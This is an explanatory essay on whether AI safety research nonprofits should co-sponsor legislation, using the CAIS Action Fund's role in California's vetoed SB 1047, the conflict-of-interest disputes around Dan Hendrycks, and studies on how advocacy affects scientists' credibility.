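# Should AI safety research nonprofits co-sponsor legislation? The CAIS Action Fund and California's SB 1047

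## What did the CAIS Action Fund do as a co-sponsor of SB 1047?

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February. Both houses of the legislature passed it by the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Three private organisations, called the bill's "sponsors", worked on it with Wiener. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a charity led by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks that does technical research on the risks of AI.

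A research organisation that helps make a law takes a side in a political fight, and people who rely on its research may read its findings differently as a result. It may also know the subject better than anyone else willing to help write the rules. Whether it should sponsor bills depends a good deal on what sponsors do, and in California they do much more than endorse them.

The three sponsors of SB 1047 brought different expertise and concerns to the bill. The Action Fund had technical knowledge and close ties to CAIS's researchers, and its senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, became the bill's most visible defender after Wiener. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, represented the generation that would live with the technology longest. Economic Security California Action was concerned about a few companies dominating the AI market. When Wiener's office announced the bill in *Senator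 Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, that group's director, Teri Olle, mostly praised CalCompute, a part of the bill that had little to do with catastrophes and planned a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with tests for "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical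 infrastructure, or from a model committing what would be a serious crime with little human supervision; or something comparably grave. The developer would have had to publish the protocol with redactions, report safety incidents to the state attorney general, and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have let the attorney general sue developers who broke the rules and given legal protection to employees who reported them.

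### Sponsors and authors

In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the legislator who introduces it. In California, that legislator is called the author, and a sponsor is an outside group that proposes the bill or helps draft it, then works to get it passed. For its 2015 investigation *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*, the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED asked legislative staff what made a group a sponsor and got a different answer from each office. A taxpayers' lobby said sponsorship meant taking "ownership". Jerry Hill, then a state senator, wanted to reserve the word for bills that interest groups control from start to finish, including which amendments to accept, and said he carried no such bills. No rule requires legislators to name a sponsor. They volunteer the names on a form, and committee staff copy them into the bill's written analysis.

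Wiener's office did disclose the sponsors of SB 1047, in its first press release. The committee analyses in both houses named them too.

*Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature* (LeBov and Micheli, 2023), a guide for lobbyists, gives the fullest description of a sponsor's work. LeBov and Micheli warn that a sponsored bill is "truly your responsibility" and that the sponsor becomes an extension of the legislator's staff. Before a bill is introduced, the sponsor researches the problem, drafts the language, writes a fact sheet, and talks to the people the bill would affect, committee staff, and the governor's office. It also has to find a legislator to author the bill, which LeBov and Micheli consider harder than ordinary lobbying for or against one. After the bill is introduced, the sponsor negotiates with opponents, decides whether to urge the public to write and call, and lobbies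 committee members and their staff.

The sponsor then picks witnesses and prepares their testimony, which lasts about two minutes. LeBov and Micheli say this usually matters little because most members have made up their minds before the hearing. The sponsor starts lobbying the governor's administration early and makes a last check before the bill reaches the governor's desk. If the governor vetoes it, the sponsor works out what went wrong and decides whether to try again.

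Sponsored bills are common in California, and they become law more often than other bills. In *Groups as Lawmakers*, Kroeger (2022) used California bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found that 40% of the bills introduced listed an outside sponsor, as did more than 60% of the bills that became law. A bill with a listed sponsor was therefore more than twice as likely to become law as one without. KQED found a similar gap for the 2013–14 session, when 67% of bills with a listed sponsor became law, compared with 43% of all bills. Only about 15% of bills listed a sponsor in that session, so roughly 39% of the rest became law.

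These figures don't isolate the effect of sponsorship. Groups with money and experience choose bills they think they can win and authors who can carry them, so those bills might have done well without sponsorship. A former lobbyist told KQED that a sponsor needs the right coalition, message and legislator. Kroeger found that the link held after matching, a method that compares sponsored bills with unsponsored ones that resemble them on measured traits. That rules out some simpler explanations, but matching cannot correct for traits nobody recorded, such as how winnable a bill looked to an experienced lobbyist.

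The sponsor labels are also unreliable. The *San Jose Mercury News* had counted sponsors on 39% of bills in 2007–08, and one legislator's chief of staff told KQED that the Capitol learned from that coverage to stop naming so many. Lobbyists added that sponsors who might embarrass a bill's author sometimes go unnamed. The listed sponsors may therefore be disproportionately those whose names help a bill, in which case the gap in success rates partly reflects who was willing to be listed.

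### Why CAIS set up a separate organisation

Wiener seems to have sought out the three groups that co-sponsored SB 1047, whereas LeBov and Micheli assume that a group with a problem goes looking for a legislator. He had been going to "AI salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists argued about the technology, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten. In 2023 he released an intent bill, which states aims and leaves the working provisions for later. Calvin told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* in May 2024 that Wiener then approached the three groups for help developing it.

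The Action Fund was new. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit tax filings, dates its formation to July 2023, and InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, dates its determination letter from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to that September. On the podcast, Calvin said CAIS created it partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept contacting CAIS. He later told the news site Pirate Wires that CAIS founded it after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". Pirate Wires corrected its article in response, but the correction gives a slightly different order, in which Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS set up the Action Fund, and Wiener then asked the Action Fund to co-sponsor. The order matters because, if the offer of co-sponsorship came first, CAIS built its lobbying arm at least partly for this bill.

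Calvin's other reason was that CAIS wanted a body that could do more direct policy work, which he said charities are not able to do. This overstates the legal restriction, because charities may lobby within limits. CAIS is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so it can take tax-deductible gifts. The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), which may spend all its money on lobbying if the lobbying serves the organization's purpose, but its donors get no charitable deduction.

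The clearest limits apply to charities that file a one-page form choosing what the tax authority calls the expenditure test. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out a sliding scale on what the charity spends on its charitable purposes in a year. For a charity that spends $10 million, it works like this:

| Part of annual spending | Share it may spend on lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
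| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $8,500,000 | 5% | $425,000 |
| **Total: $10,000,000** | | **$650,000** |

The allowance reaches its maximum of $1 million when a charity spends $17 million. Political Law Briefing (2026) explains that only a quarter of the allowance, or $162,500 in the example, may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators. A charity that overspends in one year pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that lobbies excessively over four years may lose its exemption. Charities that never file the form face a vaguer test, whether lobbying makes up a "substantial part" of their activities. If such a charity loses its exemption, the IRS can tax its lobbying spending for that year at 5%, and can charge managers a further 5% if they approved the spending knowing it would probably lead to that loss.

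According to Cause IQ, the Action Fund took in $718,870 in 2023, spent $139,139 and had two employees. A charity spending about $761,000 a year could legally have spent all $139,139 on lobbying. But the Action Fund was just starting up in 2023, before Wiener introduced the bill, and part of the money went on getting the organisation running. It may have spent far more in the campaign year. A charity could also legally co-sponsor a bill, but having a separate organisation freed CAIS from the limit on charities' lobbying and let it keep lobbying off the charity's own books.

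The Action Fund did less to separate itself from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in public. Its website describes it as a nonpartisan advocacy organisation, but it uses the research charity's name. Astral Codex Ten, in a post sympathetic to the bill, listed the co-sponsor as the "Center for AI Safety". Wiener's office also linked the two organisations in its August 2024 release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, which quoted Calvin for the Action Fund and then Hendrycks, as executive director of CAIS, welcoming the vote.

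### Drafting, amendment and passage

Calvin described the drafting most fully on August 19, 2024, to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity with a podcast. He said that Wiener's intent bill held high-level aims and that the sponsors put "technical meat on the bones". The sponsors kept working on the bill after it was introduced. On Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Precision-Guided Podcast*, Thomas Woodside, a policy analyst at the Action Fund, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice talked about advocating for the bill, meeting legislators and industry experts, and amending the text in response to what they heard. Calvin had also asked people who knew the testing business what compliance would cost, and he estimated it at a single-digit percentage of the cost of training a model.

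The bill changed substantially between spring and autumn. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for an April 2 hearing, describes an early version. That version had no $100 million floor and covered any model above 10^26 operations, as well as any model that could be expected to perform about as well. Before training, a developer had to determine whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities. If it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Otherwise, it had to adopt safeguards, including a shutdown capability and a safety protocol.

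By June the bill included the $100 million floor. Calvin said that Wiener added it partly to answer the complaint that the bill would crush start-ups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, set out the committee's own amendments. They placed the regulator under a five-member board, required outside audits from 2028, and removed an exemption for models whose developers had judged them safe in advance. The AI company Anthropic then asked for changes, and Calvin estimated that Wiener made "a good fraction" of them, some in altered form. The revised bill dropped the threat of perjury and the Frontier Model Division; cutting the division also saved money in a year of large state deficits. The bill kept the audits but moved their start up to 2026. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis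 on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, thought the result was less ambitious and probably better.

Meanwhile the Action Fund did the public part of a sponsor's job. Soon after the bill's introduction, Hendrycks posted a long defence of its provisions online and linked to a page, paid for by the Action Fund, that urged visitors to contact their legislators. This was grassroots lobbying, which a charity may do only within the smaller allowance. On July 2 Hendrycks, the director of a research charity, testified for the bill before the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which approved it the same day by 9 votes to 1. If LeBov and Micheli are right about hearings, his testimony probably changed few votes.

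The bill advanced easily for one so contested. The Senate passed it 32–1 on May 21, and the Assembly privacy committee approved it 8–0 on June 18, according to the roll calls in LegiScan's *Votes*. The full Assembly passed it on August 28. Wiener's office announced that vote the same day as 49–15, which was probably an early count. The roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 members in favour, and the Wikipedia article of the same name gives 48–16. The Senate approved the amended text 30–9 the next day, according to the same Wikipedia article. Opposition had grown since May, even though the bill had become milder.

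### Who wrote the bill?

In July 2024, Pirate Wires reported that the Action Fund had written SB 1047 "in all but name". It cited no draft or correspondence to support this. Its main evidence was an interview Calvin gave in May. It quoted him as saying that the sponsors provided "technical advising" while Wiener and his staff made the final decisions on what went into the bill.

The original transcript is machine-generated and badly garbled, but it supports both halves of that quotation. Between mentioning the advising and the final call, Calvin also said a few words about "amendment to language", which the tidied version omits and which suggest that the sponsors worked on the wording as well. Elsewhere in the conversation, he said that "we" wanted the bill's definitions to reflect "our intent". When he praised Wiener's grasp of detail to 80,000 Hours, he said the senator wanted to be sure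 he understood "what we were doing" and agreed with it, which sounds like a legislator closely checking his sponsors' work. Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, likewise credited the three co-sponsors with much of SB 1047's "specifics and support".

"Technical advising" probably understates the Action Fund's part, at least in the first detailed version of the bill. Calvin had a stake in the bill and was speaking while opponents were attacking it, so he had some reason to emphasize Wiener's role. "In all but name" overstates the Action Fund's part. Wiener had announced his aims before the sponsors began drafting, and two other organisations worked on the text with the Action Fund. By August, a legislative committee and an AI company had also reshaped parts of the bill that the sponsors had defended in the spring. If Calvin's account of who decided is right, SB 1047 would hardly count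 as a sponsored bill under Jerry Hill's strict definition, which requires the sponsor to decide which amendments to take.

Sponsors in Sacramento ordinarily draft language for legislators, and LeBov and Micheli list this among a sponsor's first duties. It was less usual for a sponsor to be connected, as the Action Fund was, to a research charity whose director had also co-founded an AI safety company, Gray Swan. The bill the Action Fund worked on would have required developers to test their models and pay for outside audits.

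## Did the Action Fund's side have a conflict of interest?

Gray Swan launched publicly on July 16, 2024, two weeks after Hendrycks testified for SB 1047 in the Assembly. Its website gave his title as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". Within a day, critics of the bill pointed out that Hendrycks was promoting a law that would make AI developers check their models for dangers, and that he had co-founded a company that sold tools for doing so.

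A conflict of interest is actual if the public decision could change what the person owns or earns, and apparent if outsiders have good reason to suspect this but are mistaken. Someone can have either kind without having done anything dishonest.

### Gray Swan

Pirate Wires made the fullest case against Hendrycks on July 19. It argued that the bill he had helped bring about would require outside audits of large AI models, and that auditors would need data on how those models behaved under test. Shade, one of Gray Swan's first two products, could collect such data. Gray Swan would therefore find customers among the companies the bill regulated, and Hendrycks could profit from a market he had helped create. The article added that developers and regulators might favour a company whose co-founder had worked on the rules, and that if its tests became the accepted ones, he would gain "enormous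 power" over the industry. It cited Gray Swan's contract with the UK government as a sign that the company was already close to regulators. The contract, worth about £129,000, was to provide safeguards and measurements of offensive cyber capability.

Pirate Wires corrected its account of how the Action Fund was founded and withdrew a statement that the Frontier Model Division would designate the auditors. The withdrawn statement was close to accurate for the version of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* that an Assembly committee considered on June 18, under which the division would accredit auditors. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists a further amendment on July 3. Neither correction affects the argument that audits need test data and that Gray Swan could supply it.

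Hendrycks had answered his critics two days before the article appeared. He compared the bill's audits to those done by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which check "did you actually do the stuff you said you did" and not whether the testing was good enough. He said that Gray Swan had no plan to offer such audits and that he, as an adviser, was not involved in any such work. Pirate Wires replied that he was also a co-founder, that the lack of a plan didn't rule out offering audits later, and that an accounting-style audit would still depend on data from a tool like Shade.

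Hendrycks was mostly right about the audits. In the June version, an accredited auditor would certify that a developer had met its obligations under the bill. The final version also called for compliance audits, and Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, described the result as a certified report listing any noncompliance. But the June version required developers to have a safety protocol with tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk. An auditor could hardly certify that a developer had met this requirement without forming some view of whether the tests were good enough.

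His reply also left out a more direct source of demand for Gray Swan's products. The bill required developers to test their models whether or not anyone audited them, and it did so well before the audit requirement was added. The April 8 version was especially relevant to a testing company because it required developers to explain how their testing took account of modifications by "third-party experts" trying to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. The final bill did not include that wording.

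Still, the bill would probably not have brought Gray Swan much business. Developers could have done their own testing, and few of them would have had to comply. The Assembly privacy committee estimated that a model would need about ten times the computing power of any existing model to be covered. It also noted that these developers already claimed to follow similar procedures, so they might have bought some testing tools anyway. Gray Swan had won its UK contract without any such law.

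On July 25, Gray Swan (2024) responded that it had no position on SB 1047, that it would not become "an AI compliance auditing company", and that its business model did not depend on the bill. To avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict", Hendrycks would divest his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Like Hendrycks's own reply, the statement addressed audits but not the duty to test. A tool that finds weaknesses in a model would be useful to a developer legally required to look for them, whatever its intended purpose.

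Hendrycks therefore had a real conflict of interest, though probably a small one. While he was campaigning for the bill, he had a financial stake in Gray Swan, a company that could plausibly have gained from it. Pirate Wires offered no evidence that he had shaped any part of the bill to suit Gray Swan, and its prediction that he would come to dominate AI safety standards depended on a long series of events turning out in the company's favor.

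Divesting removed the conflict from then on. If Hendrycks followed through promptly, he had no shares that could gain from the bill by the time the legislature passed it in late August. His decision is also some evidence that he wasn't backing the bill mainly to enrich Gray Swan, since someone with that motive would more likely have kept the shares and stepped back from the bill.

But as a co-founder, he presumably still had his stake when he testified on July 2. Gray Swan was operating in secret then, so legislators had no easy way to learn of the stake unless someone told them. Pirate Wires did not report whether he had told Wiener or the committees. His critics would have had much less to say if he had publicly disclosed the stake or given it up before campaigning for the bill. Because he divested only after they criticized him, they could reasonably wonder whether he would have done so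 otherwise. He also stayed on as an adviser, so Gray Swan kept whatever advantage it got from its connection with him.

It isn't clear how much money Hendrycks gave up. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten first wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in AI company equity because of the accusations, then corrected this in a footnote. The Gray Swan stake, which caused the conflict, was worth far less. By Hendrycks's own account, the $20 million was equity in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that he had turned down.

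### The clause on nonprofit experts

Pirate Wires also worried that Hendrycks could end up setting the safety standards for the whole industry. The best support for this concern was a clause that its article didn't mention and that the legislature had deleted in April.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 20 text describes a category called "covered guidance". It included guidance from the new state regulator and the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), standards from standard-setting organisations, and industry best practices. The bill defined those best practices to include practices "commonly or generally recognized by relevant experts in academia or the nonprofit sector". A developer that wanted to certify a model as safe before training it had to take all of this guidance into account, and one that couldn't certify its model had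 to implement all of it.

Under this clause, a testing method could have become compulsory once enough researchers at universities and nonprofits accepted it, even if no public body had adopted it. CAIS employed such researchers, and by persuading others in the field to accept its methods, it could have helped make those methods legal requirements for the companies it studied. CAIS could not have done this alone, because the clause required common or general recognition, but the bill did not say who would decide which experts were relevant or whether they agreed.

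This would have been a conflict over influence more than money. An organisation that helps write a bill has an obvious interest in a clause that gives legal weight to the opinions of people like its own staff. The clause was also reasonable, because AI companies had an incentive to adopt undemanding practices. A law based only on those practices would have let the companies set their own standard, and outside experts were a natural check on that.

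The clause was still in the bill on April 8. The Legislature's April 16 amendments removed the reference to academia and nonprofits but kept the part about the practices of other developers. In June the Assembly privacy committee dropped "covered guidance". Developers would instead have to "consider" guidance from the regulator, NIST and "other reputable standard-setting organizations". A research nonprofit might have hoped to count as one of these organizations, but the duty to consider its guidance would be much weaker than a duty to follow it.

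The charge therefore has some force against the early drafts but very little against the versions that the full Senate and the full Assembly voted on. The bill's versions don't record who proposed the clause or who wanted it removed, so they can't show whether the Action Fund was trying to increase CAIS's influence.

### Funders and Elon Musk

Opponents also objected to CAIS's funders. Pirate Wires put CAIS's grants from Open Philanthropy at around $10 million. Open Philanthropy was a large funder associated with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has become strongly concerned with the dangers of AI. Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts to rein in technology* (2024) reported that CAIS had received millions from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He was Open Philanthropy's main backer, so the two reports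 probably describe much of the same money.

Some critics treated these connections as reason enough to dismiss the bill. Fortune (2024) quoted Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, responding to a list of the bill's supporters with "EA just doing EA things". The newsletter From the New World claimed the bill served only "AI Doom's billionaire donors".

A funder's convictions are a different kind of influence from a financial stake. Someone who owns part of a testing company can profit from a testing requirement even if it makes nobody safer. A funder who supports it because they fear a catastrophe has no such reason to want a useless rule. Opponents can also dispute the funder's beliefs in public, which they can't do with a shareholding. If strong convictions counted as conflicts of interest, nearly every organisation that campaigns for a cause would have one.

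Funding can still bias an organisation. Researchers at CAIS might find it hard to conclude that AI was much less dangerous than they had thought if a major funder supported them because of that danger. The funder would not have to ask for anything, because it could choose organisations that already agreed with it. Legislators therefore had good reason to ask who funded CAIS and to compare its claims about risk with those of researchers with other funders. But the grants are not evidence that anyone expected to profit from SB 1047. If a donor also owned shares in a company that the bill would help, the donor would have a financial conflict of interest, even if they were sincere.

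These suspicions outlasted the bill. Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that the White House adviser David Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had accused some safety advocates of acting in their own interest or that of billionaires behind the scenes. OpenAI also used subpoenas to ask about funding from Musk.

Hendrycks had been safety adviser to Musk's company xAI since 2023. TIME reported that he got the job after emailing a senior xAI employee to ask how the company planned to approach safety, and that he took a salary of $1 a year and no equity to avoid conflicts of interest. He later made a similar arrangement with Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reported that this job paid $12 a year, also without equity.

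Musk endorsed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Alexander guessed that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit. Although Hendrycks was unpaid or nearly unpaid as an adviser to xAI, he might have lost his influence over safety there if he had fallen out with Musk, which could have made him reluctant to criticise the company. But this doesn't explain his support for SB 1047. He was defending the bill months before Musk endorsed it, and it would have applied to xAI if the company trained a large enough model. A newer company might still benefit from a law that slowed the market leaders, but Hendrycks had no equity in xAI and would not have shared in the gains. His role there was worth disclosing, and TIME and Semafor had both reported it before Musk's endorsement, but it was a weaker possible source of bias than his stake in Gray Swan.

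### The opponents' interests

Many of the bill's opponents had much more money at stake than Hendrycks did. Venture firms, including Andreessen Horowitz, pressed Wiener to change the rules that made developers responsible for versions of their models that others had modified. They told him companies would stop releasing models publicly if they could be held liable for what others did with the models. As Semafor explained, many start-ups preferred to build on free models from companies such as Meta, so the firms were also protecting their investments. Google, Meta and OpenAI, which also opposed the bill, would have had to pay to comply if they trained large enough models.

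The closest parallel to Hendrycks was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who opposed the bill. She argued in a Fortune op-ed that its "kill switch" would harm open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, cited her when they came out against the bill. Lovely's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* pointed out that neither Fortune nor the congressional statements mentioned her billion-dollar AI start-up, which Andreessen Horowitz had backed.

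Lovely also called Li's claim about the kill switch false, and the bill's text supports him. Since June, the bill had required developers to be able to shut down only the copies of a model that they controlled, not copies that other people had downloaded. But readers would have to check the bill to learn this. Knowing about Li's company gave them a reason to check, but did not by itself show that she was wrong.

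Anyone who thought Hendrycks should have disclosed his stake in Gray Swan should have expected the same of Li. She had founded a company backed by a venture firm that was fighting the bill, and politicians were relying on her as an independent expert. The press and politicians were tougher on Hendrycks than on her, which was unfair to him.

That unfairness does not excuse his own conflict. Legislators know that a venture firm has investments to protect and can allow for this when it lobbies them. They have less reason to suspect that the director of a research charity has something to sell, so a small stake they don't know about can mislead them more than a large one they know about.

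## Does sponsoring a bill cost a research organisation its standing as a neutral expert?

Hendrycks could end his conflict of interest by giving up his shares in Gray Swan, but the Action Fund couldn't drop its commitment to SB 1047 while sponsoring it, because a sponsor's job is to get its bill passed. Even a research organisation with no financial stake in a bill might therefore lose its standing as a neutral expert, whose findings people on all sides accept because they don't see it as a party to the dispute.

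The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for experts in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. Pure scientists publish their findings and leave others to use them. Science arbiters answer policymakers' factual questions. Issue advocates argue for a particular policy. Honest brokers explain the range of possible policies and leave the choice to someone else. Pielke thought advocacy was legitimate, but he objected to "stealth" advocacy, in which experts push for a policy while claiming only to report the science.

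The Action Fund was openly an issue advocate. An honest broker would have compared SB 1047 with the alternatives, such as federal rules, laws on particular uses of AI, or leaving the matter to the courts. CAIS could hardly have done that convincingly while its affiliate was lobbying for one of the options.

### Arguments against sponsoring

A sponsor has to defend a whole bill, including parts it would not have chosen, and keep defending it as it changes. In the spring of 2024, the sponsors of SB 1047 were defending a version with a new state regulator and perjury penalties, and by late August they were defending one without either. An outside researcher could have said which version was better, but if the Action Fund had called the original too harsh or the amended version too weak, opponents would have quoted it against the bill.

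Sponsorship also gives an organisation a stake in its own findings. Suppose CAIS had discovered that summer that the best available tests often missed a model's dangerous abilities. Other researchers would have wanted to know, but the result would also have been an argument against a law that relied on testing. CAIS might well have published it anyway, but outsiders couldn't have known if it hadn't, and that would have given them some reason to discount the results it did publish. *Advocacy defending science or destroying it*, a paper on climate scientists, describes a similar concern, that people will suspect that political values are shaping the science or think experts are abusing their trusted positions.

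Safety researchers also depend on AI companies for access to models and for frank conversations. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and a company might be more guarded with an organisation lobbying to regulate it. It is hard to tell how much this happened. Anthropic negotiated over the bill, and at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter to Newsom supporting it. After the veto, Dean Ball, a critic of the bill at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, wrote that he hoped to work with the AI safety movement on smaller bills, in a post quoted by Astral Codex Ten. But a company can negotiate with a bill's supporters and still decide not to show them its unreleased models.

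### Arguments for sponsoring

Few legislators could define which AI models a safety law should cover, so they have to get the wording from someone else. Wiener knew what he wanted the bill to achieve and looked for people who could turn his aims into provisions. If safety researchers had turned him down, he might have relied more on the companies. Industry groups were ready to supply arguments. The American Prospect reported that when eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom urging him to veto the bill, their letter echoed much of the language in lobbyists' letters.

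This is a good argument for helping legislators, but a weaker one for sponsoring their bills. An organisation can explain how to define a model without campaigning for the law that uses the definition. A defender of sponsorship could point out that occasional advice wasn't enough, since SB 1047 went through several rounds of amendment and someone who understood the technology had to check each one. But an adviser who took no position on the bill could have checked them too, if Wiener had kept asking.

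Open sponsorship has a clear advantage over informal influence. Committee analyses name a bill's sponsors, as a California State Assembly analysis of a later AI bill did, so readers can take the sponsors' interests into account, while private advisers may leave no such record. In Pielke's terms, a listed sponsor is at least not a stealth advocate. But the listing is useful because it shows that the organisation has taken a side, so it can't also keep the organisation neutral.

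CAIS may have had little standing as a neutral expert even before the bill. In May 2023 it published a statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Garry Tan dismissed the bill's supporters for their ties to effective altruism, and would probably have done the same if CAIS had only endorsed the bill.

The fight over SB 1047 may even have improved the safety movement's reputation on the left. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that socialists used to call people who warned of AI catastrophe stooges for the technology companies. He was surprised by how fairly socialist magazines covered the bill, and thought it helped that the movement had now opposed some of those companies. If he was right, the campaign won over people who distrusted the industry while alienating some who worked or invested in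 it. That could suit a campaign group, but an organisation that wants both sides to accept its test results would have more reason to regret it.

### Does a separate lobbying organisation protect the charity?

Setting up the Action Fund did little to separate its reputation from CAIS's. The American Prospect called the Action Fund the "lobbying arm" of CAIS and said Hendrycks had helped craft the bill. The article was sympathetic to the bill, so the magazine had no motive to embarrass CAIS by tying it to the campaign.

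A different name might have helped people distinguish CAIS from the CAIS Action Fund, but the shared name was more honest. A different one would have made the connection harder to notice, and critics who found it could have accused CAIS of hiding its lobbying.

CAIS could have done two things to separate its research from the Action Fund's lobbying. Hendrycks, the charity's director, could have left the testimony and the articles supporting the bill to the Action Fund's staff. Once he had testified himself, the legal distinction between the two organisations was unlikely to mean much to anyone listening. CAIS could also have stated publicly that nobody who worked on the bill would have a say in what its researchers studied or published. A determined critic would still have objected that the lobbying organisation grew out of the charity, but these steps would have given everyone else some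 reason to treat the research separately.

### Experiments on advocacy and credibility

Most experiments on how advocacy affects experts' credibility concern climate scientists, and they suggest that the public is fairly tolerant of scientists who advocate. John Kotcher and colleagues ran one of the best known in 2014 and published it in 2017. They surveyed 1,235 Americans, according to The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*. Each participant read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six versions of a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work. The versions ranged from describing recent evidence to calling for a specific policy.

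One of Kotcher's co-authors explained the results in The Conversation. Participants found Wilson just as credible when he called for action on climate change as when he described new evidence. His credibility was also no different when he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, which is close to what Pielke's honest broker does, or when he argued for lower emissions from coal plants. Only his call for more nuclear power plants hurt his credibility, and Eos reported that the drop was slight.

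The study tested only mild advocacy, since participants rated all of the posts as more scientific than political. They also saw only a short post, whereas a bill's sponsor argues with opponents for months. The nuclear result suggests that the particular policy matters more than advocacy itself. SB 1047 was popular with voters but not with much of the AI industry, so sponsoring it might or might not damage an organisation's credibility, depending on whose opinion the organisation needs.

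Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) found in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* that advocacy slightly increased credibility. They analysed responses from 996 Dutch adults who had read a text by a fictional professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. Half read a neutral version, and the rest read one in which he urged everyone to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers then rated him on a seven-point scale for nine qualities, such as competence, honesty and concern for society. The picture beside the text also varied, making four groups, whose average scores all fell between 5.1 and 5.3. When the groups were combined by text, the advocate scored significantly higher, mainly because readers found him more sensitive.

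Van Sebille and colleagues acknowledged that greening a garden is much less controversial than regulating a major industry. Even so, they found a small sign of polarisation. Readers who were less worried about climate change tended to rate the advocate lower than the neutral professor, while more worried readers rated him higher.

*Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy* (Cologna, Knutti and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of about 900 members of the public in the two countries. Respondents thought that advocacy made a scientist less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy. A research organisation that sponsors a bill could therefore keep the public's trust but no longer be seen as neutral. A co-author added in Scientific American's *The Public Wants Scientists to Be More Involved in Policy Debates* that support for advocacy weakened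 when the survey named a policy. In the United States, 74% thought climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies, but only 62% supported them advocating a carbon tax. The figures for Germany were 70% and 51%. Sponsoring a bill always means advocating a named, detailed policy, so public support for it may also be weaker.

Party politics does more damage to credibility. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) showed two samples totalling 3,700 Americans profiles of invented academics whose political leanings came from real tweets. In the first sample, people found strongly Republican scientists 39% less credible than neutral ones and strongly Democratic scientists 11% less credible. The penalty was 9% for moderate Republicans and 7% for moderate Democrats. Respondents marked down scientists from the other party most, and Democrats rated Democratic-leaning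 scientists about as highly as neutral ones. Alabrese and colleagues also tested 135 journalists, who rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones. Their 5% penalty for Democratic scientists was not statistically distinguishable from zero, probably because many of the journalists were liberal.

Eos had noted that people might react differently if an institution did the advocating. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) tested the effect of one institution's advocacy, the scientific journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in 2020. In the summer of 2021, Zhang told half of a sample of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement rated *Nature* much less well informed, by 0.85 standard deviations,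 and less impartial, by 0.63. About 23% of them asked to read its articles on vaccines and new COVID variants, compared with 37% of the Trump supporters who hadn't read about the endorsement. Their trust in American scientists in general also fell, though much less. Biden supporters' trust in *Nature* barely rose, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

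Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement by *Nature* very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had made one. An organisation with a reputation for neutrality may therefore lose the most trust by taking sides. CAIS had already warned publicly about extinction, so its sponsorship of a safety bill would have surprised few people. A body known only for testing models impartially might lose more trust by sponsoring the same bill.

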